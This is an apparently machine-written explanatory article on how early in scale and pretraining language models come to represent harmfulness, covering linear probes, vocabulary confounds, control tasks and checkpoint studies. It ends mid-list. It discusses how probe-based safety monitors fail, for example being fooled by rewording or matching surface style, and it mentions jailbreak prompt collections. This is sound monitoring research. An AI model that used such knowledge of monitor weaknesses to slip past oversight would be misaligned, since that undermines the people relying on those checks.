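# How early in scale and training language models internally represent harmfulness

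## What does it mean for a language model to represent harmfulness?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers that carry information about the text, such as what language it is in, whether a statement is true, or whether a request is harmful. A probe is a simple classifier that reads such information from the numbers. Researchers have studied how large a model must be, and how much training it needs, before a probe can tell harmful text from harmless text. The question matters in practice because a probe adds almost no computation to running a model and could serve as a monitor. The answers vary considerably, and much of the variation comes from differences in the examples, the probes and the criteria for success.

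### Inside the model

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two outputs to every token's vector, one from an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. An activation is the vector a model computes for a token at a given layer.

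OLMo 3 32B belongs to a family of models whose weights are public for every stage of training. It has 64 layers, and each activation has 5,120 numbers (*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, 2026). A 20-token prompt therefore produces 1,280 activations, and anyone who wants to probe the model has to choose among them.

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. They start out random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses 37 checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2, spaced 1,000 training steps apart, the last saved after about 76 billion tokens.

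Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow or refuse instructions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning or reinforcement learning. If a probe can read harmfulness from a base model, that representation cannot have come from safety training.

### What the word "harmful" covers

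In this research, "harmful" is a dataset label. A person or another model has sorted texts into two groups, and a probe learns to reproduce the sorting. The label covers at least four different things.

Harmfulness can mean toxicity, as in statements that demean people. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of 274,186 statements that the language model GPT-3 wrote about 13 minority groups. Half are toxic and half are benign. Earlier collections relied on profanity and slurs, but 98.2% of the statements in *ToxiGen* contain neither.

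A request can be harmful without being insulting, such as "How to make a bomb." Researchers usually take harmful requests from AdvBench, a list of 520 direct instructions to do something harmful, and often take harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of harmful and safe responses to questions that people wrote to provoke bad answers. Each label applies to the question and answer together, and a pair is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, including animal abuse and terrorism. Although the questions were provocations, 44.64% of the 333,963 pairs were labeled safe, because a good answer can make the pair safe even when the question is bad. Annotators agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label 81.68% of the time, so some of the labels a probe has to reproduce are ones that people dispute.

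Probing studies do not always follow that design. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace use only the questions from BeaverTails as their harmful examples and contrast them with Alpaca. This is a reasonable way to collect many harmful requests, but each label describes a question and its answer together, and the probe gets only the question. Comparisons across datasets have a similar problem. The classifier in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) scores almost the same on BeaverTails as on AEGIS 2.0, another safety dataset, but the first score is for classifying responses and the second is for classifying prompts.

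Reblitz-Richardson tested descriptions of immoral acts using minimal pairs, which are two examples that share all their text except the words that decide the label, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A harder set avoids morally loaded words. One of its pairs contrasts giving the last loaf of bread to a *hungry* stranger with giving it to a *wealthy* stranger, and neither adjective is bad in itself. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) uses minimal pairs of requests written by Anthropic's language model Claude. For one pair, Claude turned a question about counterfeiting into one about which home printer produces passable twenty pound notes, then wrote a harmless version about stage money.

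A result for one of these labels may not hold for the others. A model could distinguish toxic statements from non-toxic ones well but harmful requests from harmless ones badly, and either finding could be reported as a result about "harmfulness".

### Building a linear probe

The basic recipe, as Belinkov (2021) sets it out in *Probing Classifiers*, is to leave a trained model as it is, run text through it, and train a second classifier to predict some property of the text from the model's internal vectors. The details are where probes differ. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, went through them with some care on 12 models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters:

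1. **Collect activations.** The fit used 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. Before anything else Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation, because AdvBench prompts end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts mostly do not. Without that step a detector of full stops would have separated the two sets almost perfectly.
2. **Choose a token position.** Attention only reaches backwards, so the last token is the one position whose activation can depend on the whole prompt, and many studies use it. Others combine all the tokens, by averaging them or by taking the largest value in each coordinate.
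3. **Fit the probe at every layer and choose one.** Another 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts decided which layer worked best.
4. **Test on held-out data.** The test prompts played no part in the fit or in the choice of layer. Some came from AdvBench and Alpaca again, others from three collections that the fit had never touched. One of those, XSTest, supplied 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones.

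A model's harmfulness direction depends partly on the procedure used to find it, including the choice of position. Llorente-Saguer derived one direction from last-token activations and another from largest-value activations, on the same layer of the same models. The two directions were about 73° apart, but each separated harmful from harmless text well.

As for the fit itself, there are two common ways. Write *x* for an activation. A logistic probe computes

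p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight for each number in the activation, w·x is the weighted sum, and b shifts the threshold. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the harmful examples and close to 0 for the harmless ones. Wu and Wei's last-token probe for a 7-billion-parameter model has only 3,584 weights.

Researchers deliberately use a small classifier to test what a model represents, because a powerful one might memorise its examples or compute harmfulness itself from other information in the activations. Its success would then be little evidence about the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* uses a six-layer classifier with 12.6 million parameters, which may make a good monitor but gives weaker evidence about what the model represents than a small one would.

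The other way needs no training at all. Average the activations of the harmful examples, average those of the harmless ones, and subtract:

w = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

This vector is the difference-of-means direction, the most common version of what researchers call a harmfulness direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain when it differs from the direction logistic regression finds. Suppose the activations also encode an unrelated feature, along a line that is not at right angles to the feature of interest. Logistic regression tilts its w to cancel the interference, which helps it classify, but w then no longer points along the feature of interest. In their experiments on true and false statements, the difference of means classified about as well as logistic regression, and intervening along it changed the model's output more.

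### Six points by hand

Suppose an invented model has activations of only two numbers, and that three harmful examples average to (3, 2) and three harmless ones to (1, 1). The direction is the difference between these averages, w = (2, 1). The score of a point is then twice its first number plus its second.

| Example | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (4, 3) | 11 |
| Harmful B | (4, 1) | 9 |
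| Harmful C | (1, 2) | 4 |
| Harmless D | (2, 2) | 6 |
| Harmless E | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Harmless F | (0, 1) | 1 |

AUROC is the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one. Here, A and B each score above all three harmless points, and C scores above E and F but below D. The harmful example therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1.

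The probe also needs a threshold to classify examples. The point halfway between the two means, (2, 1.5), scores 5.5, so b = −5.5 is a natural choice. Example A then gets p = sigmoid(5.5), about 0.996. C gets sigmoid(−1.5), about 0.18, so the probe wrongly classifies it as harmless. D gets sigmoid(0.5), about 0.62, so the probe wrongly classifies it as harmful. Accuracy is four out of six. Moving the threshold would change the accuracy but not the AUROC. No linear probe could classify all six examples correctly, because D lies inside the triangle that A, B and C form.

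### Probe error and false alarms

Large improvements in AUROC look small near the top of its range. An increase from 0.98 to 0.99, for example, halves the number of pairs in the wrong order. Wu and Wei therefore report probe error, which is 1 minus AUROC. For the six points, probe error is 0.11.

Even probe error can be misleading for a monitor in real use. Most traffic is harmless, so a low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. At a rate of 1%, every million harmless requests would trigger 10,000. A stricter measure is the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate (TPR at 1% FPR), which is the share of harmful examples caught when the threshold is set so that 1% of harmless examples raise an alarm. Measuring it requires at least a hundred harmless examples, and preferably thousands.

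Two probes with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of harmful prompts when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose two probes each score 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The first probe's only error is to rank two harmless prompts above every harmful one. The second's only error is to rank two harmful prompts below every harmless one. Each orders 9,800 of the 10,000 harmful-harmless pairs correctly, so each has an AUROC of 0.98. If one false alarm is allowed, the second probe catches 98% of the harmful prompts. The first catches none, because any threshold low enough to catch a harmful prompt would also flag both of the misranked harmless ones.

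Real probes show a milder form of this. Across 12 models, Llorente-Saguer found a mean AUROC of 0.975 for the difference of means and 0.982 for a direction tuned to maximise AUROC. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the two methods caught 70.6% and 79.7% of harmful prompts, respectively. A 9-billion-parameter guard model (a separate model that classifies prompts or responses as safe or unsafe) had an AUROC of 0.94 on the same test but caught only 30%.

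Even these figures are probably optimistic, because the threshold was chosen on the test prompts themselves. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold chosen on one dataset does not carry over to another.

### Early in what?

"Early" here means either few parameters or little training. The probing literature also uses the word for early *layers*, and the two uses are easily confused. A barely trained model might represent harmfulness in its first layers, even if a fully trained one does so only in its late layers.

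Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, took 360 pretraining checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model and fitted probes for toxicity and other properties at each of its 32 layers. Probe accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated. At any checkpoint, it tended to be highest in the middle layers. The best depth may well depend on the model and the concept, since *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that toxicity consolidates in the later layers of Google's Gemma-2-2B.

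The choice of layer can also distort a finding about training. Maruyama and Pace picked layer 15 because it worked best in the finished assistant, and used it for all 39 checkpoints. This keeps the comparison simple, but it could miss information that is in other layers early in training.

### Decodable, general, used

Probing became popular between 2016 and 2019 and showed that many kinds of information can be read from a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that researchers still have to consider carefully what they can conclude from the mere presence of information. Researchers can make three increasingly strong claims about harmfulness, and each could have its own onset, the first checkpoint at which a probe passes a stated accuracy.

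In the weakest sense, a model represents harmfulness if harmfulness is **decodable**, meaning that some probe separates harmful from harmless on held-out examples from the same source. Maruyama and Pace got a very high AUROC from OLMo 3 7B near its random starting point, when it had learned almost nothing. Random vectors still differ from token to token, which can be enough for a probe to separate two datasets that use different words. Belinkov notes that some researchers therefore insist on comparing every probe with one fitted to a randomised copy of the model.

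A stronger claim is that the probe **generalises beyond surface cues** such as vocabulary, so it still works on new sources and phrasings. Probes can be much less accurate on new datasets. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) fitted a logistic probe for each of 55 kinds of harm. Mean accuracy was 0.90 on held-out prompts of the same sort and 0.65 on other datasets.

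Low probe accuracy also needs careful interpretation. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a probe whose accuracy fell from 99.2% on familiar data to 12.1% on AdvBench. AdvBench contains only harmful prompts, so a misplaced threshold could produce that result even if the probe still scored harmful prompts above harmless ones. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the probe had lost that ordering.

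The strongest claim is that the model **uses** the information. A probe cannot establish this by itself, because its training does not depend on what the model outputs. Researchers can test the claim by changing the activations and observing the model's behaviour. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on the statement that Chicago is in Canada, swapped in single activations from a run on the same statement about Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Steering is a blunter test that adds a multiple of a direction to the activations (h′ = h + αv). In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a model was asked whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Steering the instruction along a harmfulness direction flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along a separate refusal direction generally did not.

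Steering shows that a direction *can* change a model's output, which falls a little short of showing that the model ordinarily relies on it. Base models are harder to test because they haven't been trained to refuse, so the experimenter has to measure some other behaviour. Qian and colleagues steered the later chat model with directions taken from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining. This worked for several properties, including toxicity, but it is evidence about how the chat model responds. Whether the checkpoint itself used those directions remains open.

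## How much of a probe's success is only vocabulary?

Results from an untrained network give reason to doubt that a harmfulness direction has anything to do with harm. At each of 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace computed a difference-of-means direction for each of seven BeaverTails categories, such as violence and privacy violation. Each direction came from up to 1,000 harmful prompts and an equal number of harmless ones from Alpaca. At step 0, with random weights, the directions already separated held-out prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9, and the score stayed near its ceiling through the rest of training. All seven categories followed almost the same curve. Defining onset as the first checkpoint with an AUROC above 0.85 would therefore place the onset of harmfulness before any training.

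### How random weights can separate the prompts

Random weights contain no information about harm, so any signal a probe finds in an untrained model must come from the text itself. Before training, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens are random but fixed, so "bomb" always gets the same one. Layers add to a token's vector without erasing what was there, so the token's identity stays readable many layers up. Random attention also spreads its weight fairly evenly over earlier tokens, so the activation at a late token contains a rough average of the words before it.

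Suppose, to keep things simple, that the activation is exactly that average:

x = (1/n) Σ c_v e_v.

Here n is the number of tokens in the prompt, c_v is how often token v occurs in it, and e_v is that token's random vector. The weighted sum that any linear probe computes is then

w·x = (1/n) Σ c_v (w·e_v),

which is a weighted word count. Each occurrence of a token contributes a fixed amount, and word order makes no difference. For the difference of means, the weights have a simple form. Vectors drawn at random in thousands of dimensions lie almost at right angles to one another, so the other tokens contribute little to w·e_v, and

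w·e_v ≈ (f_v − g_v) |e_v|²,

where f_v is the average share of a harmful prompt that consists of token v, and g_v is the same share for harmless prompts. A token's weight is roughly how much more common it is in the harmful prompts. Anyone could build nearly the same classifier by counting words, with no network at all.

A real untrained model doesn't compute this average exactly, because its feed-forward networks and normalisation steps distort the sum. But the score of 0.9 suggests that much of the signal survives. Maruyama and Pace suspect the same mechanism, in which a linear direction picks out a small set of telltale tokens from token identity alone. One of their side experiments fits this explanation. They computed a truth direction at the same layer from true and false statements about cities, and its AUROC rose over pretraining instead of starting near the ceiling. So not every dataset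 produces a high score at step 0.

### Changing the test prompts

In their next experiments, Maruyama and Pace kept the directions fixed and changed the test prompts. They first had a language model rewrite the prompts. They gave it the whole training set for a category and told it to keep each request's meaning but avoid the training vocabulary by using rare synonyms, clinical terms or obscure slang. At early checkpoints, AUROC fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories.

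If the rewriting had removed every cue, the probe's AUROC on the untrained network should have fallen to 0.5. It stayed higher, so some cue survived. For violence and privacy, AUROC stayed near its ceiling even at step 0. In a trained model, that result could have been mistaken for evidence that violence is an easy concept to learn. At step 0 the weights are random, so the result can't reflect anything the network learned, though the two categories might still be easier for the trained model.

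The leftover cue may come from the rewriting instructions, which required harmful prompts to match the training set in length and punctuation but set no such requirement for harmless prompts. A probe could detect a difference in punctuation because marks such as question marks are tokens too. Maruyama and Pace list punctuation among the candidates they have not yet tested.

They then tested the same directions on new datasets, using harmful requests from MaliciousInstruct and harmless prompts from several other collections. AUROC was still unexpectedly high at some early checkpoints and fluctuated between checkpoints. Since none of these prompts came from the training sources, simple overlap between training and test prompts cannot fully explain the scores. But collections of harmful prompts may still share patterns across sources, such as asking for instructions in a particular form.

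The clearest result came from matched prompts. The harmful ones were from AdvBench and HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, and each harmless one was a cleaned copy of a harmful one, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The untrained network scored only near chance on these prompts, and AUROC rose with training, as one would expect of something the model learns. In an earlier draft, Maruyama and Pace put the untrained scores at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, the upper end of which is somewhat above chance. When they replaced the cleaned prompts with reworded versions, high scores reappeared early in training. Only the harmless prompts had been reworded, so the direction could separate the two sets by phrasing.

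The rise on matched prompts is better evidence of learning than anything in the original comparison, but the model may have learned only about words. Single words such as "bomb" and "bread" still distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. In a random network, the vector for "bomb" is unrelated to the vector for "gun", so a direction fitted on prompts about guns does not help classify prompts about bombs. Pretraining gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so the same direction can then work for both. This alone could raise AUROC on the matched prompts, even if the model does not represent the meaning of a whole request.

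### Where the matched prompts came from

Wang and colleagues built these datasets to find out what probes for malicious prompts had learned. They fitted a support vector machine, another simple classifier, to the last-token activations of instruction-tuned models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Within a given pair of harmful and harmless datasets, its accuracy was above 98%. A naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100% on the same task, and above 95% on most pairs.

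The next test used the cleaned prompts. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. The correct label for cleaned prompts is "harmless", so an accuracy of 24.4% means that the probe classified about three quarters of them as harmful.

| Model | Original prompts | Cleaned prompts | Cleaned, then reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
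| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes classified a request as harmful largely because it had the form of an AdvBench request. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless content, they mostly classified it correctly. They also responded to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, which include questions like how to kill a Python process. Probes on the first layer after the token lookup, where a model has barely begun to combine words, still scored 94% to 98% on familiar data.

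Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned surface patterns. That seems right about these probes, but it is weaker evidence about the models. AdvBench and Alpaca contain no harmless requests written in AdvBench's style, so nothing in the training data penalised a probe for relying on style. The same activations could have contained a cleaner signal of harmfulness, and training would not have favoured it over style.

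Wang and colleagues also believe the models have such knowledge, because the same models classified 96.5% to 100% of prompts correctly when asked directly. But that test again used Alpaca and AdvBench, plus two similar collections, rather than the cleaned prompts, and word counting can also do very well on data of this kind. The rising curve from Maruyama and Pace is stronger evidence, since it comes from matched prompts and AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

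### How common the problem is

Vocabulary can also predict the labels in safety datasets other than BeaverTails and Alpaca. Wu and Wei examined 26 public safety datasets and could score a bag-of-words baseline on 14 of them. This baseline is a classifier that uses a text's words and adjacent word pairs but no activations. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. They kept examples with the same conversation or template in the same part of the data, so the baseline could not succeed merely by recognising a template from its training data.

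A probe can improve considerably on a vocabulary baseline of 0.70, but where the baseline is 1.00, even a perfect probe is no evidence that the model represents anything beyond words. The other 12 datasets have no usable baseline score, so they may be better or worse tests.

Wu and Wei also ran a probe that reads every layer of Qwen2.5-7B on the same 14 datasets. With only 32 labelled examples, it reached a median AUROC of 0.90. In a study of onset, datasets like these would make it hard to distinguish a model that has learned a lot about harm from one that has learned a little.

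### Building pairs that word counts cannot solve

To control for vocabulary, Wu and Wei created a new dataset, General harm, with 522,671 minimal pairs, most of them based on requests from 31 public sources. For each pair, Claude rewrote a harmful request as a real person might type it, without explicitly stating the crime, and then wrote a harmless version that kept as many of the words as possible.

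In the banknote pair described earlier, the two requests differ only in the words "twenty pound" and "stage money". Both contain "printer", "passable" and "notes", and neither contains "counterfeit", which was in the original question. To separate them, a probe needs to detect that the request is criminal when it involves real currency but not when it involves theatrical props.

Pairs can still leak across the dataset as a whole. If harmful requests often contain "never" and their twins rarely do, a word counter can use that, however well each individual pair is matched. Wu and Wei therefore kept a running list while Claude wrote:

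1. For every word outside a short list of function words, a program counted the pairs with that word on the harmful side only, and the pairs with it on the harmless side only.
2. When the difference reached 30 pairs, the word went on the list as owed to the other side.
3. The program updated the list every minute, and later pairs were supposed to pay the debt or use the word on both sides. One such pair asks how to hold a worker to a debt she can never pay off, and its twin asks how to help a worker out of one.

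The list did not fully work. By the end, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the twin by 13,896. For "own", pairs with the word only in the twin were more common, by 14,815. A round of editing reduced these differences to 7,377 and 5,988, respectively.

A classifier that checks only whether one word is present has an AUROC of 0.5 plus half the difference between the word's rates on the two sides. The remaining imbalance for "never" is 1.4% of all pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.507. So neither word helps a classifier much by itself, although a bag-of-words classifier can combine many small imbalances.

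The filters could also have created some vocabulary differences between the harmful and harmless requests. They rejected harmful requests containing words such as "illegal" or "steal", and harmless ones containing phrases such as "without getting caught". Any of these expressions still in the data can therefore appear in only one of the two groups.

The pairs are also less minimal than the banknote example suggests. The median pair differs by seven words, and only 15% differ by three or fewer. An automatic check flagged at least one label as questionable in 5.26% of pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed mild or unclear. Wu and Wei kept those pairs, so some of the probe error on this dataset may come from disagreement about what counts as harmful.

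Even so, vocabulary alone helps a probe much less on these pairs than on two unrelated collections. The section on small models discusses a fall in probe error with model size on these pairs, which is difficult to explain by a few alarming words.

### Do probes beat keyword matching?

Marios Tsatsos tested this directly in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, with probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones that use the same alarming words. For instance, "How can I kill a Python process?" has a counterpart about killing a person. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups by type of contrast, trained each probe on seven of them, and tested it on the remaining one.

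The best text-only classifier, which used short character sequences, reached an AUROC of 0.728, and one that used single words reached 0.679. The probes reached 0.878 to 0.931 and outperformed the text-only classifiers in every group for every model. On these prompts, the activations clearly contain information that word counts do not.

The probes' advantage over the text-only classifier shrank on prompts from OR-Bench, a collection built to detect models that refuse too readily. Tsatsos used 1,319 of its prompts that sound harmful but are harmless, along with 655 toxic ones. The probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840, against 0.640 for the text-only classifier, a margin of 0.03 to 0.20. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but harmful-sounding prompts, compared with 0% to 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. A test with Alpaca as its only source of harmless prompts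 would therefore have shown almost no false alarms.

Some of the 29% to 42% may be labelling disputes, since OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process. The text-only baseline may also have been too weak. It learned from 450 prompts and could not relate "murder" to "kill" unless both appeared in them, whereas a model's activations already contain such relations from pretraining. A baseline that averaged pretrained word vectors, ignoring word order, would be a fairer comparison. If a probe beat that baseline, it would be better evidence that the model combines words to represent whether the request is harmful.

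### Control tasks

Another check changes the labels but keeps the text the same. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "run" might always be tagged as an adjective. A probe can only do well on this task by recognising each word and memorising its tag, so its control accuracy measures how well it can do from word identity alone. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control.

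On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but their selectivity, the gap between real and control accuracy, is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe's success is therefore much weaker evidence about the model.

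Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first. Training checkpoints could differ in the same way. A probe's accuracy could change because words became easier or harder to identify, even if what the model represents about harm stayed the same.

Harmfulness labels belong to whole prompts, so the control needs adapting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it for another property. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a chain of reasoning will help a model reach the answer. Because the probes might rely on the state's position in the chain, the control gave all states at one position the same random label. For harmfulness, a researcher could give all prompts with the same main verb the same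 random label, then subtract the control's AUROC from the real probe's.

Shuffling the labels prompt by prompt is a weaker check because it breaks the link between labels and vocabulary as well as the link between labels and harm. Maruyama and Pace did this 20 times and got a mean AUROC of 0.512, which is reassuring about their procedure, but a probe that relied entirely on vocabulary would also have scored about 0.5. The more useful finding is that the 20 scores spread further apart at later checkpoints, so a single run there can look good or bad by chance.

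A weakness of selectivity is that it assumes the activations hold nothing that helps predict the random labels, so that any success on the control task comes from the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on its control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, although other tests in the paper had suggested it was the most selective probe compared. Control tasks are still rare in work on harmfulness. Wu and Wei ran none and relied on how they constructed their pairs.

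### What an onset date needs

The onset date depends on the baseline that the probe's score is compared with. Chance is too low a baseline, because a probe on a model with random weights can reach 0.9. A study should run the same probing procedure at step 0 and fit a bag-of-words baseline to the same prompts and splits, then date the onset to the first checkpoint that clearly beats both. It should also refit the probe on different samples at every checkpoint, because the difference between neighbouring checkpoints may be smaller than the noise.

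The test prompts matter more than any of this. Harmful and harmless examples should come from the same source and be rewritten in the same way, since rewording only one side was enough to bring the shortcut back. Words should also be balanced between the two classes across the whole dataset. Otherwise the study may measure when a model learns that "bomb" is a dangerous word, which could be well before it can tell a dangerous request from a harmless one in similar words. Moral minimal pairs in which only the combination of words decides the label, like those in Reblitz-Richardson's harder set, come closer to testing that second ability.

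Such data is expensive to make. Where none exists, Maruyama and Pace recommend treating a high AUROC on held-out prompts from the training source as a first signal that overstates the probe's success and probably reflects superficial features.

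## When during pretraining does harmfulness become readable?

The simplest signals appear within the first few billion tokens. In OLMo 2 1B, the model with the most closely spaced checkpoints, probes could detect sentences with morally loaded words after about 2 billion tokens. By about 19 billion, they could also distinguish good acts from bad ones when the difference depended on milder words in context. Such models train on trillions of tokens, so both results appear within about the first 1% of pretraining. Probes keep getting better at some finer distinctions for much longer.

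Developers usually number checkpoints by training step. One step is one update of the weights after the model processes a batch of text, and batch sizes differ between models. OLMo 2 1B processes about 2.1 million tokens per step, and OLMo 2 7B processes about 4.2 million. Step 5,000 therefore comes after 10.6 billion tokens in the smaller model and 21 billion in the larger one.

### Toxicity in 360 checkpoints

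The longest and oldest series of checkpoints comes from Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model that Qian and colleagues probed in 2024. Amber trained on about 1.26 trillion tokens, so its 360 checkpoints are roughly 3.5 billion tokens apart. Qian and colleagues probed for five properties, using toxic and benign statements from ToxiGen and other datasets for truth, privacy and stereotypes. For the fifth, robustness, they changed the case of 5% of the letters in ordinary sentences, and the probe had to distinguish the altered sentences from the originals.

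They fitted a separate last-token probe at every layer of every checkpoint, for a total of 11,520 probes per dataset, and held out a fifth of the examples for testing. Accuracy rose early and later fluctuated. They concluded from the early rise that a model already encodes these concepts in a linearly readable form early in pretraining.

That may well be true of toxicity, but these results can't establish it. They include no bag-of-words baseline or comparison with an untrained network, and the test examples come from the same collections as the training examples. These problems are less serious with ToxiGen than they would be with BeaverTails and Alpaca, because GPT-3 wrote both the toxic and the benign statements in ToxiGen, mostly without slurs. But the two kinds of statements may still differ in their everyday words.

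The accuracy of the probe for stray capital letters in the altered sentences followed the same broad course as that of the other probes, even though stray capitals have nothing to do with meaning. A curve that rises early and then levels off is therefore weak evidence about what kind of concept the model has learned.

### Harmful prompts in OLMo 2 7B

More recently, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) studied harmful prompts directly in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*. They built a monitor that reads a model's activations and tested it on 12 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and on the finished base model.

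The monitor works in two stages:

1. **Compare each prompt with two averages.** At each layer, the monitor stores the average last-token activation of harmful prompts and that of safe ones. It then measures which average a new prompt is closer to. The measure, called Mahalanobis distance, gives less weight to directions in which all prompts vary a lot.
2. **Combine the layers.** A second fit gives each layer a weight, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero.

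Both classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how activations vary around their average. Each layer's classifier is then a linear probe with

w = Σ⁻¹ (mean(harmful) − mean(safe)).

This is the difference-of-means direction with a correction for features that vary together.

The training prompts all came from WildGuardMix. The test prompts came from WildGuardMix and seven other collections, including XSTest and WildJailbreak. WildJailbreak contains prompts written to disguise what is being asked for. A probe that had learned only the style of its training prompts would probably do badly on several of the other collections.

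Chrabąszcz and colleagues report F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the monitor flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table gives the average F1 over the eight collections, on a scale of 0 to 100, for some of the checkpoints. The last column gives the share of the total pretraining gain that the monitor had made by each checkpoint.

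| Tokens (billions) | Mean F1 | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1 | 0% |
| 5 | 54.2 | 14% |
| 13 | 64.5 | 48% |
| 26 | 70.0 | 66% |
| 42 | 72.1 | 74% |
| 210 | 76.9 | 90% |
| 839 | 78.4 | 95% |
| 5,000 (finished base model) | 80.0 | 100% |

About 74% of the gain came in the first 42 billion tokens, which is 0.84% of the total. F1 rose by almost 6 points per doubling of the data between 5 and 42 billion tokens, but by only about 0.7 after 210 billion, so the early rise would stand out even on a logarithmic axis. The monitor still had room to improve when the gains slowed, since instruction tuning later added another 10 points on the same tests.

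### What guessing would score

An F1 of 50 sounds like chance, but chance depends on how many of the prompts are harmful. Call that share p. A monitor that flags prompts by tossing a coin has a precision of p and a recall of one half, so

F1 = p / (p + 0.5).

A monitor that flags everything has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2p / (p + 1).

The share of harmful prompts, p, varies widely across the eight collections. In ToxicChat, which consists of real user queries, 13% of the prompts are harmful, so the coin flip scores 20 and flagging everything scores 23. In WildJailbreak, 90% are harmful, and the coin flip scores 64 while flagging everything scores 95. Two other collections contain only harmful prompts, so flagging everything scores 100 on them. Averaged over all eight collections, the coin flip scores 51 and flagging everything scores 71.

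The score after 1 billion tokens is thus what flagging prompts at random with a coin flip would get. The score of 72.1 after 42 billion tokens is only slightly better than flagging every prompt would get. The monitor at that checkpoint may still have been much more useful, because two monitors with the same F1 can make very different errors. But a monitor's score could also rise from about 51 to 71 just from flagging more prompts. Some of the early rise could therefore come from a shift in the threshold, and we can't tell how much from the averages alone. AUROC would have avoided this problem because it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

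The final score is easier to interpret. On seven collections of harmless prompts, such as Alpaca instructions and school mathematics problems, the monitor on the finished base model correctly passed 94.5% on average. It wasn't flagging everything, so an F1 of 80 reflects a real ability to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It is less certain when most of that ability developed, despite the 74% figure.

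The series also lacks a word-count baseline. Testing on several collections rules out some shortcuts, but dangerous words such as "bomb" appear in harmful prompts across all of them.

### Moral words before moral combinations

Reblitz-Richardson tried to separate the effect of individual words from the effect of their combination, using 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B spaced only 2.1 billion tokens apart. The simplest dataset has 240 minimal pairs that differ in one morally loaded word, such as "betrayed" in place of "greeted".

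The harder dataset has 200 pairs, in which the verb stays the same and the context decides whether the act is good or bad. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 50 pairs of each of four kinds:

- **Motive:** someone lies to her parents to *protect* her younger brother, or to *humiliate* him.
- **Target:** the last loaf of bread goes to a *hungry* stranger, or to a *wealthy* one.
- **Consequence:** someone keeps a secret so that his sister stays *safe*, or so that she stays *hurt*.
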